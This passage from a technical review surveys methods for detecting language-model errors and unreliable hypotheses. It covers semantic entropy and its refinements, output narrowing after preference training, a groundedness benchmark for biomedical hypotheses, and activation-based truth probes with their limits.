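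Some hypotheses from language models turn out to be right. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, cite a project in which a model proposed drug combinations for breast cancer and laboratory experiments later confirmed some of them. Variety can even help in this work, and some discovery systems use surprise to choose their experiments, as a later section describes.

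### Uncertainty from the task and from ignorance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task, for example when a question is ambiguous or has many good answers, and a better model would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust an answer, but semantic entropy measures the two together.

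Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, try to separate them with a method called spectral uncertainty. One of their examples is the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about a team or a player.

1. **Clarify.** A second model, GPT-4o in their experiments, writes up to ten clarified versions of the question, such as "Which team …" and "Which player …".
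2. **Sample.** The model under test answers each version ten times.
3. **Compare.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From these, Walha and colleagues compute a matrix of similarities between answers, with 1 for identical ones, and divide it by the number of answers. The entropy is −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix.
4. **Split.** The entropy of all the answers pooled together is the total uncertainty. The average entropy within each version counts as ignorance, and the difference between the two counts as task uncertainty.

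If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to one version and "Yogi Berra" to the other, the entropy within each version is zero. If the two answers also have a similarity of zero, the pooled matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of which is task uncertainty. If their similarity is 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is only 0.56 nats. Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so it can't reflect partial similarity.

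The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of test. The first measures how well the score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones. It uses AmbigQA, which contains real questions that annotators marked as ambiguous or not, and AmbigInst, which contains artificial instructions. The second measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, which consists of Google Search queries.

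| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Spectral uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.692 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.604 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.864 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.860 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.919 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.848 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.762 | 0.816 |
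| Errors, Natural Questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy is close to chance at identifying ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. This makes sense because a model's answers to a clear question can vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its answers to an ambiguous question may all follow the same reading.

Spectral uncertainty does better in every row, but the error tests use the total score, so they do not show that the ignorance part alone predicts errors better. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested their version of that part on seven datasets with GPT-5.4, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.63. On AmbigQA, where separating the two sources of uncertainty should help most, it reached 0.615, compared with 0.623 for ordinary semantic entropy.

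This method has a more basic problem with hypotheses. It separates ambiguity from all other sources of variation, but hypothesis generation needs a way to separate ignorance from variety among good answers. An ambiguous question has several readings, each of which may have a single right answer, while the biologist's request has one reading and many good answers. Clarifying the request would not reduce the variation among the ten sound genes, so the method would count that variation as ignorance.

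In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how widely a set of embeddings spreads out, using the logarithm of a determinant that corresponds to the squared volume the embeddings span. They apply this measure to rephrasings of a question to detect ambiguity, and to repeated answers to detect missing knowledge. They point out that a spread of answers indicates a limitation of the model only if the question is unambiguous. They tested the two uses separately, the first on AmbigQA and another set of ambiguous queries, and the second on TriviaQA and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. A clear request with ten good answers would pass the ambiguity check and then get a high score for missing knowledge.

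### Answers that the sample missed

Other refinements of semantic entropy deal with answers that a model could have given but that did not appear in the sample. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. In one scenario, the sampled answers have a combined probability of 0.8: 0.5 for George VI and 0.1 each for "Queen Elizabeth II", "Queen Elizabeth" and Edward VIII. In the other, each probability is halved, so answers outside the sample hold 60% of the probability instead of 20%. Semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both scenarios, because it rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to one.

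Their method skips the rescaling. It spreads the missing probability evenly over all the possible meanings, including one for "any other answer". It also divides the probability of a vague answer, such as "Queen Elizabeth", between the meanings that answer could have. The resulting entropy is 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on trivia, reading comprehension, search queries and simple arithmetic, with ten models and five short answers per question. It beat seven other detectors in most comparisons, though often by a small margin. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832.

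For hypotheses, the correction may make matters worse. The method measures total uncertainty, and when a question has hundreds of good answers, a small sample misses most of them. The missing probability raises the score even if every missing answer is sound. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also warn that the method overestimates uncertainty for long answers, which tend to have low probabilities. This could affect hypotheses, which are long when given with their reasoning.

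McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples fall into k groups, and f of these groups contain only one answer, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of groups is

kn / (n − f).

Suppose ten answers form groups of five, three, one and one. Then k is 4 and f is 2, so the estimate is 40/8, or five groups, one of which has not appeared yet. But if all ten answers differ, as in the biologist's case, f equals n and the formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues then instead use an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another.

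Unlike most studies of semantic entropy, the one by McCabe and colleagues includes questions with many right answers. They assembled a set of 131 such questions, called POTATO, with up to 722 acceptable categories of answer per question. A model that chose evenly among 722 categories would have an entropy of ln 722, or 6.58 nats, but the entropy of ten samples would be at most ln 10, or 2.30. For each question, they compared estimates from ten samples with the entropy of a hundred samples. Their correction reduced the mean squared error on POTATO for all five models tested, for example from 1.91 to 0.73 for Phi-3.5.

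This is a better estimate of how widely the answers spread, but it doesn't measure whether they are good. In Pawar and colleagues' experiments, the same correction raised the AUROC on AmbigQA only from 0.623 to 0.634, a negligible difference with 198 questions.

### When an open question gets one answer

Besides being high for sound hypotheses, entropy can also be misleadingly low. A model may repeat one answer to a question that has many, and the low score then reflects its narrow output rather than its knowledge.

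After pretraining, chat models are trained to follow instructions and then, usually, to produce answers that people prefer. This further training often makes their output less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and reports that more than 94% of calls gave the same option. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After preference training, every answer had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions, whereas the earlier training on example answers had preserved the variety.

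The best-known study of open questions is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 real user requests that have no single right answer, and had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

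These figures need a comparison, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic measurement and found an average similarity of 0.805 in their own sample. But when they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to one request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this comparison. Neither study compared the models' answers with human answers, so we can't tell whether the models' ideas are less varied than people's.

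Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted answers by content, which is closer to what semantic entropy does. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The "effective number" of metaphors was 1.86. This is the exponential of the entropy, so the entropy was about 0.62 nats, even though the request has countless good answers. The average entropy of individual models can't be higher, because pooling different models never lowers the entropy below their average. A detector would therefore treat the river as a fairly safe answer, although its popularity has nothing to do with truth.

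Time was one of the least varied of the study's twelve topics. When the models were prompted to use startling imagery or avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. Narrowing is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' outputs can be more varied than the texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

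### Why preference training favours the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the narrowing to "typicality bias" in preference data, meaning that the people who compare answers during training tend to favour familiar text. According to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, these raters prefer answers to which the original model gave a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct, so measuring their preferences more accurately would not remove the bias.

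A standard model of preference training shows what this does to rare hypotheses. Suppose training maximises the average reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. The best new probability of each answer is then proportional to p·e^(r/β), where p is its original probability. If the answers are equally good but familiar ones earn a bonus, so that r = α ln p, this becomes

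p^(1 + α/β).

If four equally sound hypotheses start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The rarest hypothesis becomes a third as likely as before. Entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.08 nats, so the model looks more certain, although training has added no information about which hypothesis is true.

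Raising the temperature is a poor way to get novel hypotheses. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that higher temperatures are only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. *Verbalized Sampling* instead prompts the model to give several answers with a probability for each. This could produce hypotheses that ordinary sampling rarely would, though the probability stated for an untested hypothesis is still only the model's estimate.

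Using a model to judge the hypotheses may reintroduce the preference for familiar answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges preferred text they found easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it. The paper's own experiments suggest that post-training is not the main cause of this preference, because it made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed which text they preferred as judges.

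### Wrong answers that hide behind agreement

Narrow output also hides errors on ordinary questions. Pawar and colleagues measured how often all the sampled answers had the same meaning when the model was hallucinating, which makes semantic entropy zero. The rate ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. The 99% may partly reflect their method of grouping answers by the similarity of their embeddings, since two long summaries can have similar embeddings and still differ in a crucial number.

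Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets nearly half of the answers a model repeats every time are wrong. To separate these from the correct ones, they use logits, the raw scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. On questions where all samples agreed, their score had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy has 0.5 by definition. They expect this to work because logits tend to be larger on the kind of material a model was trained on. If so, the score partly reflects how familiar the material is, and a correct answer about an unfamiliar subject could look risky even when the model gives it every time.

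Another approach is to change the model so that its errors vary more. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found in a pilot study that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. They then trained three models on correct answers in many wordings, and afterwards trained them to prefer lists of varied wordings to repetitive lists. The training rewarded only variety of wording, but the meaning of the answers also began to vary, mainly where the models were hallucinating.

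With both steps, the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.778 to 0.810 for Llama and from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of Qwen's gain came from ordinary training on the task, which raised the AUROC to 0.803 without the extra wordings. All three test sets contain factual questions with known answers. The method depends on correct answers keeping the same meaning while wrong ones vary, but sound hypotheses also vary in meaning.

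### Testing hypotheses against later papers

One can check hypotheses against evidence instead of measuring how much a model's answers vary. Xiong and colleagues built the TruthHypo benchmark for this from PubTator 3.0, a database of biomedical relations extracted from scientific papers. They gave a model two items, such as a chemical and a gene, and asked how the two were related. The test relations came from papers published from 2024 onwards, after the models' training data ended. They kept only relations that several papers reported, and removed pairs that the database already linked in papers from before 2023. They also added pairs with no known relation, for a total of 2,024 questions.

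A hypothesis therefore counts as true in this benchmark if later papers support it, which comes close to testing answers that were new to people. However, the filter does not cover papers from 2023, so a relation first published that year could have been in a model's training data. Also, "no relation" means only that the database contains none, so the benchmark counts a correct prediction of a link that nobody has reported yet as an error.

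Each question offers three options, such as a positive relation, a negative relation or no relation. GPT-4o chose correctly 61.8% of the time from memory and 67.0% with extracts from the database and from older papers. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 43.2% from memory. Only one of the three options counts as right, so the format removes the difficulty this section began with.

Xiong and colleagues paired the benchmark with a detector called KnowHD. A language model splits a hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into individual claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves related passages from papers published before 2023, related entries from the database, or both. A language model then judges whether this material fully supports the claim. The hypothesis's groundedness score is the share of these claims that are fully supported.

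Hypotheses with higher groundedness scores were more often correct. On the questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0% of the time when it had both kinds of extracts, but 72.8% of the time on hypotheses with groundedness above 80%. Xiong and colleagues also used the score to choose among five hypotheses for each question. With both kinds of extracts, accuracy over the whole benchmark was then 63.4%, compared with 59.9% for a single answer. When the model worked from memory, choosing by groundedness gave 59.8% accuracy, lower than the 61.9% from a majority vote. Xiong and colleagues did not compare the score with semantic entropy.

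In a more open task, GPT-4o-mini used background information on each topic to write five free-form hypotheses. Xiong and colleagues selected 54 pairs in which one hypothesis had a much higher groundedness score than the other, and asked two experts which was more likely to be true. The experts chose the better-grounded one 59.3% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test that treats all 108 judgements as independent, but two opinions on the same pair are not independent. The experts were also judging plausibility rather than confirmed truth, because no later experiment showed which hypotheses were true.

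Groundedness can recognise a new conclusion that follows from known facts, which a measure of agreement cannot do. But the conclusion is one of the claims that KnowHD checks, and older papers may not support it. Suppose four known facts lead to one new conclusion. Unless the judging model infers the conclusion from the retrieved material, only four of the five claims are supported, so the hypothesis scores 80% and just misses the group with the highest accuracy. A hypothesis that depends on two unrecorded steps would score lower, even if both steps are true.

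## Probes that find correct answers the model rarely gives

A truth probe doesn't require documents that support a hypothesis, as a groundedness score does, or a model that often gives the right answer, as a majority vote does. The best evidence that truth probes can recognise correct answers the model rarely gives comes from two studies in which a probe ranked a model's own answers to the same question.

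### Choosing among thirty answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) first looked for the best place to read the activations. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the whole response and 0.74 for P(True).

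They trained the probe on one answer per question, the greedy answer, which a model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. They then sampled 30 answers to each test question at temperature 1 and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each way of choosing an answer, with questions grouped by the pattern of their 30 answers.

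| Pattern among the 30 answers | Greedy answer | Random answer | Majority vote | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Right at least half the time, with some errors | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| One right and one wrong answer about equally common | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten different answers, including the right one | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

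The zero in the third row follows from how Orgad and colleagues defined the group. Random choice is a fairer comparison, and the probe still did far better, with 53% accuracy against 15%. One question in this group asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer. Self-consistency would give that answer a confidence of about 3%.

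The probe also rejected correct answers that a vote would have kept. Where the model was mostly right, the probe's accuracy was ten points below the vote's, which limited the overall gain to four points. An application can't use the probe for some groups and the vote for others, because sorting questions into the groups requires knowing the right answers. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict the group from the activations, but the AUROC for recognising consistently wrong answers was only 0.67.

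The gain also varied between models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe reached 73% and the vote 71%. With Mistral-7B without instruction training, the probe scored 62%, below the vote's 65%. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on, the probes rarely beat a simple score based on output logits, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

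### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea that a model knows more than it expresses into something measurable. For one question, they take every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's knowledge according to a given scoring method is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so recognising which questions are hard doesn't raise it. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

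One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored Gemma-2-9B's answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
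| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The answer's probability ranks three of these pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five and the probe ranks all eight, so K is 0.375, 0.625 and 1. However, the probe scores all six answers below 0.5, so a detector that rejected everything below 0.5 would flag both correct answers, even though the probe ranks them first and second. Good ranking within a question therefore does not prevent correct answers from being flagged when an application uses one threshold for all questions.

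The full study covered about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these types of question because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. Three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers at temperature 1 to each question. Another language model marked these answers against the reference answer. When people checked 1,080 of the marks, more than 99% were correct after weighting to match the full data.

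If a probe is trained on whatever answers a model gives, most of the right answers come from questions the model can handle and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe could then learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model's greedy answer got right. They paired each of these answers with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at temperature 2.

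The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, which means the models could often verify an answer when asked about it directly, even if they were unlikely to produce it.

### Answers that never appeared

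In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates whenever it was missing. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any sample. The share falls to 7.2% if the count also requires that no other wording of the correct answer appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

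If an answer never appears in 1,000 independent samples, its probability is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. No method that counts samples could detect such an answer, so the probe's success is strong evidence that activations can carry information that output frequency does not. However, every reference answer names a real person or company, while some of the model's wrong answers may not. Adding real but wrong names in the same way as the reference answers would show whether the probe partly responds to that difference.

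The experiment tests whether a probe can recognise a correct answer that the researchers supply. An application would first need a way to find that answer. When the probe could choose only among sampled answers, its accuracy averaged 23.7% over the three models, compared with 22.0% for a majority vote and 21.2% for the greedy answer. Adding the reference answers raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The sampled answers included a correct one for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe missed it on almost half of those questions when choosing among samples alone. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were guesses, which would give a probe nothing to recognise.

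A model's activations may also indicate whether its answer will be correct before it states the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines small models of up to 2.6 billion parameters that pass their activations through the same layers several times. On a logic task, a probe on these activations helped to predict which of two attempts at the same question would be correct. This result rests on only 73 pairs of attempts from 43 questions, and readers of the same partial text did as well as the probe on one of the two test sets. Using the activations to make the model generate better answers did not work.

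### Filtering with a probe trained on plain statements

Orgad and Gekhman both trained their probes on question-answering data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead trained theirs on simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities, chemical elements and inventors. They then used the probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, sampling 20 answers per question at temperature 1. They kept the answers that the probe rated more than 50% likely to be true.

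The unit in this test is a single answer, not a question. Of all the sampled answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, this corresponds to the following approximate numbers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 514 | 39 | 553 |
| Wrong | 288 | 159 | 447 |

The filter rejects about 7% of the correct answers and accepts about 65% of the wrong ones. About one in five of the answers it rejects is correct. These totals don't show how the filter treats rare correct answers. If correct answers that appeared only once or twice in 20 samples made up less than 7% of all correct answers, the filter could have rejected all of them and still produced the same totals. Since the results pool all questions, part of the improvement may come from rejecting answers to hard questions.

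Bao and colleagues conclude that probes trained on statements transfer well to questions, which seems to contradict the weak transfer that Orgad and colleagues found. The conclusions differ partly because Bao and colleagues treat performance above chance as success, while Orgad and colleagues ask whether a transferred probe adds anything to the output logits. The tasks also matter, since simple factual statements and trivia both depend mainly on recalling facts.

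### Recall instead of truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because his name often appears near that word in training text. If the model produces this error in the same way as a correct fact about Obama, a probe may not be able to tell them apart.

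To test this, they gave two models 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, and recorded the greedy answers. For each answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer exceeded the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as based on a learned association. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors based on associations and 7,381 other errors.

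A probe on the activations at the last token separated errors based on associations from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Two other detectors also did worse on errors based on associations. The AUROC of the answer's probability was 0.49 on these errors, compared with 0.86 on the others, and that of agreement among five samples was 0.62, compared with 0.84. The probe was the best of the three on errors based on associations, but it was still unreliable.

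The objection applies to about 16% of the errors in this dataset. But errors based on associations are more common for well-known people, whom users are more likely to ask about. In the most popular group of subjects, these errors made up 14% of all answers and about 29% of the errors.

It is less clear that the objection explains the results on rival answers. Cheang and colleagues compared one greedy answer per question across different questions, whereas Orgad and Gekhman compared several answers to the same question. A probe that detected only whether the model was recalling something about the subject would have little basis for ranking one of these answers above another. In the Volvo example, BMW was a familiar association and had a 76% chance of being the model's answer, yet the probe ranked it fifth of six.

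A more specific kind of recall could still explain that ranking. The training text may have linked "Volvo B58" with Volvo's bus division strongly enough for a probe to detect the link, but too weakly for the model to give that answer. For a fact that appeared in the training data, such a link is useful evidence of truth. A correct answer absent from that data would have no such link, so the probe might score it like a guess. Cheang and colleagues measured how often detectors miss errors based on recall, but they did not test correct answers that a model reaches without recall.

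### How much the output already shows

Another objection is that much of the supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half of the cases, but the model always answered yes, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe, however, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

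But the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.887. It tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the threshold above zero raised accuracy to 81% without access to the activations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logits.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness better than a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which could be recognised as wrong without examining the models' activations.

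K depends only on how a method ranks the answers, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. The answers are also short names, which offer fewer visible clues than whole sentences. But Gekhman and colleagues tried only a few external scores, and P(True) alone left a gap of just 14% for Llama. Kadavath and colleagues found that worked examples improve P(True), so a better prompt might reduce the gap further.

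### Known facts that models seldom state

The studies by Orgad and Gekhman used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Outsiders usually can't read the activations of frontier models, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by their answers alone, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. It counts as known only if the model usually answers four differently worded questions about it correctly, including two that ask about it in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

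GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without writing out reasoning first. Across the models, this reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems to be available only in the activations may be knowledge the model can express in the right context. If so, a better prompt or more reasoning could sometimes produce the answer that a probe can only recognise.

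Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training set and chose answers that are hard to guess, so the models almost certainly learned the recovered answers from their training data. These answers were rare among the samples, but the facts were all already public, so the results do not show that a probe would recognise a discovery.

Arithmetic word problems are a slightly closer test of whether probes recognise new answers, since the answer to a newly written problem may not appear in any training text. On such problems, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 70% accuracy with Orgad and colleagues' probe, compared with 57% with a majority vote, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 91% with either method. However, the problems needed only familiar methods, and the probe had been trained on about 2,000 similar problems with known answers.

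There may be no comparable examples to train a probe on when the correct answer is a discovery. A probe may also have learned what people accept as true. Bao and colleagues think their probes capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, because language models learn largely by imitating human text. Relying on accepted belief would help a probe recognise Blaenavon, but could lead it to give a low score to a correct claim that most people would reject.

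## Truth probes on unfamiliar wording and unexpected truths

A correct answer can be unfamiliar to a model because of what it claims or just because of how it is worded. If a probe's score depends on how closely an answer resembles the training text, the score could be too low in both cases. Researchers have tested wording more thoroughly than content because rewording a known fact is much easier than finding a new one.

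### Known facts in odd wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered true and false statements to make them look less like ordinary text. They added typos or stray punctuation, inverted the word order like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish, all of which preserve the meaning. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth value.

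The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals. The other three contain questions, and the study joined each question to one of its candidate answers. These are MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (which requires some reasoning) and TruthfulQA. The study tested ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a linear probe, a small SAPLMA-type neural network and P(True).

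They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in ten. They checked this measure on the OLMo models, whose training text is public, by counting how often each statement's six-token sequences occurred in that text. Across the different versions of True-False, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the average count, which makes it a reasonable but inexact stand-in for unfamiliarity.

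On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC fell as the alterations raised perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline by fitting a line to AUROC against average perplexity across the versions of each dataset. The table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe with five of the ten models. A negative slope means the probe did worse on less familiar text.

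| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

The signs of the slopes are more informative than their sizes. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but some are steeper than −1, which is impossible if both axes are standardised. The decline is clear for the Llama and OLMo models but doubtful for Gemma, whose two positive slopes are no larger than their standard errors. For Gemma's linear probes, the slopes and standard errors are both 0.00 in seven of eight cases. This may only mean that the alterations produced enormous perplexities, which would flatten any line.

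The decline was at least as steep when Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The probe's AUROC was higher throughout, but its slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set. A probe can therefore be less reliable on unusual wording even when the model can answer the question correctly.

They trained a new probe on each altered version, so the decline isn't due to testing probes on text unlike their training examples. They conclude that the model's internal representation of truth is itself fragile. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies truth probes on models told to deceive, recommends also scoring one fixed probe across all conditions before drawing such a conclusion. A fixed probe would also be closer to a detector in use, which has to handle any wording. Part of the decline also has a simpler explanation, since a typo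 in a city's name can remove the information that makes a statement true or false.

Perplexity does not explain all of the results. Translation barely raised perplexity but reduced AUROC more than the other changes would predict. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the two activation probes.

The study varied only the form of known facts and did not test new ones. A new scientific result in fluent English may have a lower perplexity than "Paris is in France" with five typos. Coverage of a topic in the training text also did not explain how robust the probe was. With Llama-3.1-8B, professional medicine had the lowest perplexity of all the MMLU topics but the steepest decline, with a slope of −2.25. Electrical engineering had one of the highest perplexities and a slope of only −0.20. Part of this contrast is an artefact, because the probe's AUROC on electrical engineering started at 0.64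 and had little room to fall, and the medical questions are much longer. Even so, the results give no reason to expect probes to fail most on thinly covered subjects.

### Languages with little training text

Languages that are scarce in the training data offer a more natural test of unfamiliar form. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three tasks required recalling a place's capital, country or official language, and two used multiple-choice exam questions. For each language, they trained a classifier on the model's activations as it began to answer, labelled by whether its answer was right. The table compares the English and Bengali results, averaged over the four models. The Bengali figures are calculated from the percentage changes reported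 in the study.

| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Science exams | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
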